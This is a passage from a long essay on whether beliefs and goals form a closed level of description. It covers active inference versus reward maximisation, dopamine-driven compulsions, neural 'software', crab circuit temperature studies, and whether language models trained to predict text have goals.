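The complaint is fair to theories in which the brain only tries to avoid surprise. It is less fair to newer models that score plans by expected free energy, because agents in these models look for information. They also differ from agents rewarded for surprise itself, which could watch television static forever. Each new pattern of static is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the world, so watching it doesn't improve a plan's expected free energy score. People soon tire of static too, but human curiosity doesn't show that people minimise expected free energy, because an engineer can get the same result by rewarding a program for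 what it learns instead of for how surprised it is.

### Where the two formalisms disagree

The choice between the two approaches is a matter of taste only if they always recommend the same actions. The agent on the coloured tiles has preferences of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and its expected free energy is just the risk. One plan leads to red for certain, and another leads to red nine times in ten. To compare the approaches, we can define the utility of each colour as the logarithm of its preference.

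| | Red for certain | Red nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (lower is better) | ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | ln 0.9 = −0.105 | 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325 |

An agent that minimises risk takes the gamble, while an agent that maximises expected utility takes the certain red. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that explains why. Risk equals the average surprise of the outcomes, judged by the agent's preferences, minus their entropy, which measures how uncertain they are. The gamble has an average surprise of 0.325 and an entropy of 0.325, so its risk is 0. The certain red has a lower average surprise, 0.105, but its entropy is 0, so its risk is 0.105.

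The risk-minimising agent treats 0.9 as the share of the time it should see red, so seeing red more often than that departs from its preference. This is an odd kind of preference, because a thirsty person who prefers full cups to empty ones doesn't want one cup in ten to be empty.

A modeller can remove the oddity by making the preference stronger. Da Costa and colleagues set the preference for each state in proportion to e^(β × reward), where β represents how motivated the agent is. If red is worth 1 and blue is worth 0, a preference of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2:

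| β | Preference for red | Risk of certain red | Risk of red nine times in ten | Plan with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | The gamble |
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.041 | 0.034 | The gamble |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 | Certain red |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 | Certain red |

The agent switches when its preference for red reaches about 0.963. Da Costa and colleagues prove more generally that, as β grows without limit, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. When several sequences offer the same reward and the agent can observe its state directly, it picks the one that keeps the widest range of future states possible.

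Planning several steps ahead causes a separate problem, which stronger preferences don't fix. Suppose a thirsty person can go to a vending machine that works 80% of the time, or to a café with two counters. Only one counter is open each day, with equal probability, and a sign at the café door shows which. She has time for only one attempt. The standard form of active inference scores sequences of actions fixed in advance. "Café, then left" gets a drink half the time, and so does "café, then right", so such an agent goes to the machine. A sensible person goes to the café, because she knows she will read the sign and choose the open counter.

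Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard form of active inference is sure to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. Sophisticated inference, a newer form, assumes the agent will choose well at each later step given what it has seen by then. In the limit of strong preferences, this form maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The proofs assume the agent knows how its actions change the world and makes exact inferences.

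The difference can also disappear without extreme preferences. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proves that sophisticated inference is equivalent to maximising reward if every action has a single certain result and the reward is the logarithm of the preference. The proof covers plans that extend indefinitely into the future and give less weight to later outcomes. The equivalence holds because there is no entropy to subtract when nothing is uncertain.

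The commenter was therefore right about one version of active inference under certain conditions, but outside those conditions the two approaches can predict different behavior. To test them, an experimenter could first estimate someone's preferences from choices between guaranteed outcomes, where the two approaches agree, and then see whether that person takes the gamble. The experimenter would have to hold γ, the precision of the person's plans, fixed throughout. Otherwise a different strength of preference could explain almost any result.

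Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of purely maximising reward. But they point out that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so a far-sighted reward-maximiser would also explore to some extent.

### Drugs that change what people want

Evidence about brains shows more directly that mechanisms affect what people do, but it does not necessarily favour predictive processing. Junker and colleagues observe that once predictive processing includes desires, it resembles reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory. A finding about how people come to want things may therefore fit all three.

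Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some of these patients start to gamble or shop compulsively. In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They found that 5.0% had a gambling problem, 5.7% bought things compulsively, 4.3% had binge-eating disorder and 3.5% showed compulsive sexual behaviour. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of patients not taking one.

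The study assessed each patient only once, so it could not show by itself that the drugs were responsible. Younger patients, for instance, are more likely both to receive agonists and to have these problems. But the link remained after Weintraub and colleagues allowed for age and other differences. People without Parkinson's disease who take agonists for restless legs syndrome can also develop these problems, which often ease when doctors reduce the dose. Together, these findings make a strong case that the drugs can change what people want.

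A patient's family could not have predicted the gambling from her earlier beliefs and desires, but a doctor who knew about the prescription could at least have warned them that it was more likely. Once the craving has begun, the family can predict her trips to the casino without knowing any pharmacology. Her beliefs and desires may be enough to predict what she will do this afternoon, but not what she will want next month. A level is closed only if its future can be predicted from it as well as from the finer levels, so beliefs and desires do not form a closed level for someone starting this treatment.

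The survey figures are enough to predict the risk, without predictive processing or any theory of how the drug works. A theory is more useful for explaining which changes to expect. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly had patients with Parkinson's disease learn by trial and error which of two symbols to choose. In one pair, one symbol was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%. The researchers then paired each of these symbols with others. Patients on medication were better at choosing the 80% symbol than at avoiding the 20% symbol, and patients off medication showed the opposite pattern.

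Frank and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which bursts of dopamine strengthen actions that turn out well and dips weaken actions that turn out badly. Medication keeps dopamine high and so masks the dips. By the same reasoning, a gambler on medication might learn from wins but not from losses. The prediction errors in this explanation are errors in predicting reward. The model doesn't require that the brain predict all its sensory input or that goals consist of predictions.

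A simple active inference account does worse. Friston and Parr attribute the slowness of Parkinson's disease to low precision in planning movement, so one might expect dopamine drugs to raise γ. Suppose a patient slightly prefers staying at home, with an expected free energy of 1.0, to visiting a casino, with an expected free energy of 1.5. Raising γ from 1 to 4 lowers her probability of going to the casino from 0.38 to 0.12, because she follows her existing preference more closely. To explain why she starts gambling, a defender of the account would have to add that the drug also changes what she learns or prefers, and theories of reward learning already include a similar effect.

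### Wanting without liking

Addiction suggests that the brain separates wanting from liking, although the everyday idea of desire combines them. People usually want what they enjoy, so how much someone likes something usually helps predict whether she will pursue it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that this prediction fails in addiction, because drugs can make people want them more without making people like them more.

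Much of the evidence comes from rodents, whose liking for a taste can be measured from their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would not eat and had to be fed through a tube, but still licked their lips at sugar. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their nerve cells by about 70%. These mice left the starting box faster than normal mice and ran more directly to a sweet reward, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted sugar.

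A small experiment from 1991 provides similar evidence from people. Richard Lamb and colleagues let volunteers with a history of heroin use earn injections by pressing a lever. The volunteers worked for a low dose of morphine, although they did not distinguish it from a placebo when rating its effects. Someone who relied on those ratings would have expected the volunteers to stop pressing.

These results improve predictions about people with addictions, but researchers obtained them by measuring behaviour and altering dopamine, without relying on predictive processing. The theory can accommodate them with an active inference model in which the preference for taking the drug becomes stronger while the agent's forecast of how pleasant it will be stays the same. But a modeller who makes this change after seeing the data has only redescribed the results.

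Robinson and Berridge reported a more demanding test in 2013. Rats learned that the appearance of one lever meant that an intensely salty solution would soon flow into their mouths. They disliked the solution and turned away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to induce a severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, before they could discover that the salt would now taste good.

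A simple learner that stores how good or bad each lever has been would still avoid this lever, since it had only bad experiences with it. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with the new state of their bodies. An active inference agent could do this if its preferences covered the level of salt in its body, and so could a reinforcement learner that recalculated the value of salt as its needs changed. The experiment therefore rules out the simple learner, but it does not show that the rats relied on sensory prediction.

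### Changing one's mind in mid-movement

*Embodied decisions as active inference* (Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo, 2025) reviews hand-tracking studies in which people start moving before they have decided, head between two targets when they are unsure, and sometimes swerve from one to the other. Many models of choice assume instead that a person gathers evidence, decides, and only then moves. The effort of moving also affects the choice. People change their minds less often when the targets are further apart, and when the evidence is unclear they tend to choose the target that is easier to reach.

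Priorelli and colleagues built an active inference model that behaves in a similar way. A simulated arm starts midway between two circles. Fifteen dots appear one at a time, each in one circle or the other, and the agent must touch the circle that will receive more. The early dots can favour the correct circle, favour neither or favour the wrong one. The researchers ran 100 trials of each kind and measured how far the hand strayed from a straight path to the correct circle:

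| Chance that the first dots appear in the correct circle | Average greatest deviation from a straight path |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57 |
| 50% | 88 |
| 20% | 126 |

In these trials the agent relied only on the dots, but in others it also treated its own movement as evidence. The agent expects its hand to move left if the left circle is correct, so a leftward movement makes it more confident in that circle. Suppose the dots give the left circle a probability of 0.6, and the agent treats a leftward movement as twice as likely when the left circle is correct as when it isn't. The odds double from 1.5 to 3, and the probability rises to 0.75. But the agent moved left only because of the dots, so it has counted some of the evidence from the dots twice.

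The agent's own action makes its model of the situation look right, so it becomes more committed to its first choice. When Priorelli and colleagues varied the distance between the circles, the agent changed its mind in 29 of 100 trials when they were close together, 20 at a medium distance and 8 when they were far apart. Commitment helped when the early dots were right, because the agent settled sooner and could ignore a stray dot. When the early dots were wrong, it sometimes stuck with the wrong circle despite later evidence. Kulveit expects a similar tendency in people, on a larger scale.

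Moving before a decision is complete may also be beneficial. Priorelli and colleagues compared their model with one that decided first and then needed 125 time steps to move. Their model balanced speed and accuracy better. This gives animals that must act quickly a reason to decide this way, but it isn't evidence that they use active inference to do so. The model matches the general pattern of the human results, but the researchers have not yet fitted it to individual people's data.

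Effort and movement feed back into a person's decision, which matters for predicting her choice. An observer who knew only what she wanted and what evidence she had seen would miss the effect of the distance between the targets. A simpler theory can explain that effect by saying she weighs the effort of switching, which increases with distance. Priorelli and colleagues accept that the two explanations are mathematically related, because a modeller can rewrite penalties for effort as probabilities. Their model would also need an added preference for easy movements to explain why people favour the nearer of two targets from the start.

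The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about belief. If switching targets merely takes extra effort, a person might continue towards one that she now thinks is wrong. If she treats her own movement as evidence about which target is right, she should become more confident in the one she is approaching. An experimenter could test this by asking her, partway through the movement, to bet on which target is right, with no penalty for betting against the one she is approaching.

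A 2017 experiment by Nobuhiro Hagura, Patrick Haggard and Jörn Diedrichsen comes close to showing that knowing the predictive mechanism changes what an agent is expected to do. People judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right by moving a handle with the matching hand. As one handle gradually became harder to move, they gave that answer less often. The bias continued when they later answered by voice, although both words took the same effort to say, so the effort of moving the handle had altered their judgements and not just their choice of hand. This counts against the idea that people only weigh the effort of a movement when choosing, but a learned habit of favouring one answer would explain the result without sensory prediction.

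## Does the brain have a software level?

Dopamine drugs can change what people want, and a stiff handle can change what they judge they saw, so beliefs and goals do not form a fully closed level. The brain might still have a closed level between its molecules and a person's beliefs, like a computer's program, that researchers could study while ignoring the chemistry beneath it. Several philosophers and neuroscientists argue that evolution is unlikely to have produced such a level.

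### What brain software would have to be

Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, sets out what such a level would need. McLean's target is a claim about consciousness, which is that a digital computer small enough to fit on Earth could simulate a person's brain in real time and thereby have the same conscious experience as that person. For this to be true, some level of description of the brain must meet three conditions:

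- **Simplicity:** the computer can simulate it, which rules out tracking every molecule.
- **Causal closure:** its present state and its inputs determine its next state, with no help from finer details.
- **Completeness:** someone who knew how brain states relate to experiences could read off the person's experience from it.

McLean's test for such a simulation is that removing the unwanted detail from a brain state and then running the program must give the same result as letting the brain run and then removing the detail. This resembles causal abstraction, except that it tracks how the brain changes on its own rather than how it responds to an experimenter's interventions.

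The conditions are hard to meet together. The neuron doctrine, as McLean defines it, holds that the mind depends only on which neurons fire and when. An artificial network with about 10¹⁵ parameters could capture this, so the level is simple enough to simulate. But if other things in the brain also affect firing, the level isn't closed. Including them in the description makes it more nearly closed but harder to simulate. McLean thinks no level of the brain strikes an acceptable balance between closure and simplicity.

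### Why evolution might not have separated the levels

Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines and one machine can run many programs. A brain needs neither, because it runs a single mind for life. McLean counts learning as new input to the same program.

Keeping software separate from hardware also uses energy. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate some features of neurons, tie the program closely to the hardware. McLean reports that they can be 10,000 times more efficient than conventional chips.

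McLean's other reason is that evolution builds new mechanisms out of old ones. A programmer can write each new feature as a separate module, but one in a hurry may add a few lines to whatever functions already exist, and soon a change to one feature can break several others. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead, so its results should look more like the hurried programmer's work, except that evolution can tangle up the hardware as well as the software.

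The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) develops the point about energy in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, using the example of signalling with a forearm. If the only signals are "up" and "down", each position carries 1 bit. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, each carries 3 bits. But the richer code relies on the way an arm bends, so it would be hard to transfer to a lamp that is either on or off. Morse code transfers easily between lamps, buzzers and ink because it depends on almost none of their particular properties. Chirimuuta concludes that a code that suits every medium wastes most of any particular medium's capacity, and that animals had too little energy for such waste. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. The two do different work, though, so the comparison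 doesn't show how much of the difference comes from separating software from hardware.

Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for all its known capacities and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. The philosopher Zoe Drayson has objected to earlier arguments of this kind. She says that computing simply means implementing a formal system, and that formal systems are by definition independent of any material. Chirimuuta answers that this kind of independence is of little use if the alternative implementation would need "a data centre the size of Asia". That seems right here, because someone who wants to ignore the brain's chemistry needs a description that works without it, not just a proof that one exists in principle.

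### Fuel that is also a signal

The biological evidence comes largely from the philosopher Rosa Cao. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) disputes the assumption in the classic argument from multiple realisability that many materials could do a neuron's job. She argues that the job itself limits which materials could do it. Neurons respond to many chemicals as well as to electrical signals, alter their own connections as they work, and cannot survive without glia, the other main class of brain cells. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to do all of this too.

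ATP is a good test case. It is the molecule that carries energy around inside cells, so an engineer might expect to treat it like a computer's power supply, which has to be there but has no bearing on what the program computes. Cao describes several ways in which it also affects signalling:

| What ATP does | Effect on neurons |
|---|---|
| Carries waves of calcium activity between astrocytes, a type of glial cell | The waves alter the activity of neurons |
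| Breaks down outside cells into adenosine | Adenosine inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of the pressure to sleep |
| Gives rise to cyclic AMP inside neurons | Cyclic AMP changes how a neuron responds to later signals, sometimes in under a second |
| Influences stored calcium, through cyclic AMP | Calcium changes how readily a neuron releases its chemical transmitters |

McLean doubts that a single average level of ATP could adequately replace all this in a model, since the average leaves out where the ATP is and when it arrives. A model that tracked how the ATP spreads would also have to track whatever affects the spread, including temperature and electric fields, and the description would keep growing.

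But a chemical influence on behaviour doesn't always need a chemical description. Adenosine makes people sleepy, and caffeine keeps them awake by blocking its receptors. Yet a friend who wants to know whether someone will leave a party early doesn't need to measure her adenosine if he can see that she is tired. "Tired" is a coarse variable that sums up much of what the adenosine is doing. If ATP affects her choices mainly through a few states like this, adding them would bring the description close to closure without making it much longer. If ATP does something different at each of many synapses, and those differences affect her behaviour, no short summary will work. Cao's list shows that the influences exist, but not which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

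Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks computers give people the wrong picture of the brain's material. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm". Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Cells also change a little through their own activity, while engineers design chips to change as little as possible with use. Godfrey-Smith infers that the brain's information processing and metabolism are parts of one process, and that a computer could share only the broad outline of that process.

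In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a related proposal, which they call biological computationalism. They hold that events at different scales in the brain, from molecules to whole networks, shape one another with no clean boundary between the scales, and that the brain mixes discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuous changes, such as those in electric fields. They call these features "not peripheral, but essential to the brain's mode of computation" (quoted in Closer to Truth), and they explain the mixing of scales as a way of saving energy.

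The mixture of discrete and continuous processes is the weaker part of their case. Digital computers already approximate continuous quantities, such as the pressure in a weather model, and making the approximation finer than the noise in a system gains little. The claim about scales is more serious because it implies that no grouping of the brain's states would be closed. But explaining why evolution would link the scales does not establish how strong the links are, and weak links might make little difference to what a person does.

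### Coarse-grained and fine-grained functionalism

Cao and Godfrey-Smith both accept a form of functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does. They are not saying that minds need some special substance. They disagree with other functionalists about how finely to describe what a mental state does.

According to coarse-grained functionalism, anything that takes in information, remembers it and uses it to decide in the right way has the relevant mental states, and brain cells are just one way to produce this broad pattern. Fine-grained functionalists count much more as part of the function, including the exact timing of responses, sensitivity to particular chemicals and the way a system changes with use. Two waiters who bring every customer the right order are alike at a coarse grain, but they differ at a finer grain if only one of them slows down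 after three hours and gradually learns what the regulars like.

The disagreement affects a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers used to defend the idea that silicon could support experience. In it, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly what the neurons did. The person's behavior never changes, so it is hard to believe that her experience fades. Godfrey-Smith replies that the chips would differ from the neurons in their timing, in how much they varied from one occasion to the next and in how they changed with use, so the person's behavior would change too, at least slightly.

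Both critics limit their conclusions in ways that bear on agency. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot with the right coarse profile really perceives and learns. Cao's doubts concern the brain's functions taken together. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow capacities in restricted conditions, because these depend on far fewer of the brain's properties.

### When does an influence matter?

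Replying to McLean, Rafael Harth pointed out that a mechanism can affect a neuron's firing without having a major role in what the brain computes. A simulation that left out fluctuations in ATP might only be removing a source of error. McLean answered that there are many candidate mechanisms, so at least one probably matters. This is a reasonable bet. If there were 20 mechanisms, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds observed in the same discussion that McLean also has to show that the mechanisms that matter would take a lot of computation to simulate. If only two or three mattered, a modeller might be able to add them with little extra computation.

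Harth also suggested that the brain has enough redundancy to absorb stray influences. How well this works depends on whether the influences are independent of one another. Suppose 900 neurons signal a quantity through their average firing rate, and each neuron's rate varies at random by about 3 spikes per second. If the variations are independent, the average varies by only 3/√900, or 0.1 spikes per second. But if a chemical change slows every neuron by 1 spike per second, the average also falls by 1 spike per second, which is ten times its usual variation. It would fall by the same amount with a million neurons. Redundancy therefore protects a brain from independent disturbances to individual neurons, but not from a change in temperature, a drug or a shortage of fuel that affects all its neurons in the same way.

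The computational neuroscientist Seth Herd argued that brains are too reliable for consciousness to depend on every low-level interaction in them. If it did, people would lose consciousness whenever they entered a magnetic field or their salts were slightly out of balance. Patients stay awake in MRI scanners, whose magnetic fields are thousands of times stronger than the Earth's. This counts against the view that every detail is essential, though some may be.

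McLean's evolutionary argument leaves out the need for behaviour to stay reliable as the brain changes. A brain never has to move its program to another brain, but its own hardware is always changing. Cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, and body temperature and blood sugar rise and fall. An animal whose behaviour depended on all of this would not live long. Chirimuuta made a similar point in a 2018 review that Cao quotes, comparing living things to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air moving through it changes. There was therefore selection pressure to make some physical details irrelevant to behaviour, but none to draw the line where an engineer would. Cao agrees that descriptions at the level of the tornado's shape would be worth having, but doubts that there are many for the brain.

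Other critics thought McLean was asking for too much. Charlie Steiner noted that a faulty wire was affecting his laptop, so even an ordinary computer falls short of strict closure. McLean accepted that closure comes in degrees and claimed only that the brain has less of it than people expect.

Steven Byrnes, in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, drops the comparison with software. A mechanical adder carries out the steps of addition even though it has no program that anyone could remove and load into another machine. Byrnes thinks the same is true of the brain, and adds that an algorithm can include randomness, continuous quantities and outside inputs. He estimates that only about 0.2% of the neurons in the central nervous system deal directly with the senses, the muscles and other parts of the body. He claims that, in principle, a fast enough computer running the right program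 could replace the other 99.8% and leave the person just as competent. No computer could replace the spleen in this way. The comparison clarifies what Byrnes means by an algorithm, but it doesn't answer Chirimuuta's question of whether anyone could ever build the replacement.

Byrnes also replied directly to McLean, with an example that separates predicting someone's exact thoughts from predicting what they do systematically. A building manager tosses a coin and sets the thermostat to 20°C or 20.1°C. The difference slightly alters the temperature of Byrnes's brain in the flat upstairs, which changes what happens at a few synapses, and after a while his thoughts take a different course. He might even make a different decision about something he was truly torn about. No description that leaves out the temperature could predict his exact sequence of thoughts, but at either temperature he goes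 on speaking in grammatical sentences and looking after his children. Closure therefore fails if it has to cover every passing thought, but the example is no evidence against it if it has to cover only what he does systematically.

Models of the brain give some idea of how much detail people can leave out. In 2018, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues published a simulation of 45,000 neurons from one layer of a mouse's visual cortex, many of them with realistic shapes and electrical properties. When they replaced these with extremely simple units, the model still did satisfactorily on many of the measurements but matched data from real mice less well. Chirimuuta cites the result as a sign that the question remains open. It also suggests that a coarse description can capture the general pattern without getting the quantities right.

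### Heating a crab's stomach circuit

The best-measured case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of roughly 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It keeps producing its rhythms after researchers remove it and place it in a dish. In the pyloric rhythm, for example, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order, over and over.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked in 2004 how precisely the parts must be tuned to produce this rhythm. They built a computer model with one model neuron for each group, and combined 150 sets of neurons with 135,000 sets of connection strengths. They then compared the output of every version with recordings from lobsters:

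| Model circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All versions tested | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm fall within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Some of the successful circuits had very different connection strengths and still produced nearly the same rhythm. Real animals vary too. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured three potassium currents in the same identifiable neuron in different crabs, and found that each current differed two- to fourfold between animals.

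These results support multiple realisability, but they don't show that the details are irrelevant. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed to match the lobsters, so changing a connection at random could easily spoil the rhythm. The exact percentage depends on the range of values the researchers chose to try. The working combinations are interchangeable, but only under some conditions.

Marder's laboratory changed the temperature and found where this stops holding. In 2010 Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm became about four times faster, but each group of neurons kept almost exactly the same place in the cycle. For example, a neuron that starts firing 40% of the way through a 2-second cycle in the cold would start at 0.8 seconds. In the warmth, where the cycle takes 0.5 seconds, it would start at 0.2 seconds, still 40% of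 the way through.

Above 23°C the circuits began to fail. In a second study, published in 2012, Tang and colleagues kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks before testing them. Between 11°C and 23°C, the rhythms of the three groups were indistinguishable. At higher temperatures, circuits from the cold-water crabs became less regular than those from the warm-water crabs and differed more from one another. Many circuits lost their rhythm altogether and recovered it when they cooled.

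In 2013, Anatoly Rinberg, Adam Taylor and Marder studied the failures more closely by using drugs to isolate the neurons that set the pace, then heating them from 7°C to 31°C. Up to 23°C, these neurons behaved much as they do in the intact circuit. Above that, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, in one of two distinct ways. In the researchers' mathematical model, the way a circuit failed depended on its precise settings at 11°C, when it was still working normally. Real circuits also failed in different ways, but the researchers did not test this link in them by measuring all of each circuit's settings beforehand and using them to predict its failure.

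Up to about 23°C, the settings are nearly conditionally irrelevant: once the circuit has a normal rhythm, they make little further difference to the order and relative timing of firing. Above that temperature, they may determine whether there is a rhythm at all. An observer who had recorded only cool crabs would have had good evidence that the level was closed, but no way to tell at what temperature it would stop being closed.

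The timing holds steady over roughly the range of temperatures that *Cancer borealis* meets in the wild, about 8°C to 24°C. The match suggests that evolution can make hidden details irrelevant when an animal's survival depends on it, but not much beyond what the animal needs. This is some evidence against McLean's view that separating levels serves no evolutionary purpose. It also supports Chirimuuta's point that evolution would not favor more separation than was useful.

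### Does agency need as much detail as consciousness?

Most of the arguments about brain software are mainly about consciousness, not decisions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list Godfrey-Smith, Aru and Cao among the sources of one objection to conscious digital machines, based on biological complexity, and class it as a practical difficulty rather than a proof of impossibility. *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, a Neuroscience News summary of Milinkovic and Aru's proposal, accepts that digital systems can become more capable, but adds that "capability is only part of the story". Chirimuuta argues that digital hardware could not feasibly support human-like general intelligence, but she counts consciousness and understanding as part of that intelligence, and allows that artificial networks may already have an alien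 kind. Cao is the main exception, since her argument is explicitly about how the brain is organised, not about experience.

McLean's three conditions apply differently to a description of a person as an agent. Completeness is much easier to meet, because the description can leave out feelings that don't affect what the person does. Two people may differ in how thirst feels to them and still reach for the same cup. Closure is also easier, because the description only has to predict which cup a person takes, not the path of her hand or the firing of each neuron. Simplicity is harder, because a friend or a psychologist needs a description that fits in a few sentences, whereas a supercomputer might be able to use one with 10¹⁵ parameters.

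A few sentences can describe a person's beliefs and goals, and these predict a great deal of what the person does. Agency therefore seems to be understandable at a coarser level than the one McLean was looking for. Even if the brain has no level that a computer could run in place of the whole, "she wants a drink and thinks the cup is full" would still predict that she will reach for the cup.

The coarse description is most likely to fail when an agent learns. It has to capture how the agent's beliefs change, since its actions change with them. According to Cao, someone who wanted to duplicate a brain's function for only a few hundred milliseconds could perhaps ignore the processes by which it rewires itself, but these are much more important for learning and memory. Chirimuuta notes that this rewiring depends on chemistry that artificial networks leave out, and that such networks learn at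 very different rates from animals. Two agents could make the same choices today and different ones within a week, because one gives up a food after one bad meal and the other after twenty. Psychologists can measure how fast someone learns without knowing the chemistry, and add it to the description, but they could not work it out from what that person wants and believes now.

The coarse description can also fail for people pushed outside the range in which it works, as it did for the heated crabs. In a study published in 2004, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions and tested their attention and thinking. Some people deteriorated badly and others hardly at all, and each person tended to respond the same way every time. Their performance when rested did not explain the differences. The tests did not measure people's goals, but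 attention affects whether people achieve them.

Someone who had met two of these volunteers only when they were rested could not have predicted which would struggle after a night without sleep. Presumably something in their brains made the difference, and a researcher who found it could predict the result. A friend who had seen each of them after an earlier sleepless night could also predict it, without knowing anything about their brains.

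## Does training on prediction settle whether a language model has goals?

Neuroscientists still dispute how much the brain relies on prediction, and they have only crude ways to change what a brain predicts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to study because engineers trained them to predict text, and a researcher with a copy of a model can read every number inside it, change some of them and run it again.

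Training starts with a large network whose connection strengths are random. A training program feeds the network passages of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "I wrote a", a trained network gives "letter" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The program then adjusts the connection strengths so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability next time. To produce text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

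People who doubt that a language model could have goals often say that it only predicts the next word. This objection resembles the claim that a predictive brain has no desires, but with language models, researchers can check much of it.

### What "it only predicts the next word" can mean

Calling a language model a predictor can describe its training objective, the algorithm the network learned, or what the finished system does in use. The description is accurate for the objective of the first and usually longest stage of training. Whether it is accurate for the algorithm is an open question, because the objective scores the network's probabilities and not the steps that produce them. It leaves out a lot about systems in use, since developers usually train a model further and often connect it to tools.

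Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, sort these questions using Marr's levels. They put the training objective at the computational level, the model's representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, and its artificial neurons and connections at the implementation level. They recommend starting with the objective because people wrote it and so know exactly what it is. They compare it to the aerodynamics that every bird must obey, even though some species flap and others soar. The objective likewise limits which algorithms a network could learn without determining which one it learns.

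The prediction objective also belongs to the network's training history, and no state inside the trained network has to correspond to it. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but a thirsty person who reaches for a cup is not trying to have children. Training on prediction might likewise produce goals other than prediction, or no goals at all.

Later training changes the objective itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes the result as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) puts it: training of this kind redistributes probability among responses that the original model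 could already give. In the ideal case,

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model works through a problem carefully in 5% of its responses and guesses in the rest, and careful responses earn a reward of 1 while guesses earn 0. With λ at 0.2, the share of careful responses rises to 89%. A response that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

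Some experiments suggest that models often have the ability before reward training. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), setting just the first two tokens of a response can bring a model trained only on prediction close to the performance of its reward-trained counterpart. Reward can also make learning easier. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained on both prediction and reward was better at telling whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of 1s than one trained on prediction alone.

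Reward training changes what the model does, which matters more to the question about goals than whether it creates abilities. It also changes what the probabilities are for. During the first stage, they have the direction of fit of a belief, because the program corrects them to match the text. Reward training produced the 89% in the example because careful answers scored well, and the number isn't an estimate of anything, including how often people write such answers. This doesn't yet show that the model has a goal, since the preference for careful answers might belong only to the people who designed the score.

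### Traces of the objective in a model's mistakes

If the objective shaped the algorithm, it should affect performance even on tasks that don't involve guessing text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks, most of which had a single correct answer that could be found by following a rule. In one task, the models decoded messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did much better when the message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words, even though the rule is the same for both.

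Later in 2024 the team repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reward to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was more accurate overall but still did better when the answer was likely:

| Task | Model | Accuracy when the answer is likely text | Accuracy when it is unlikely text |
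|---|---|---|---|
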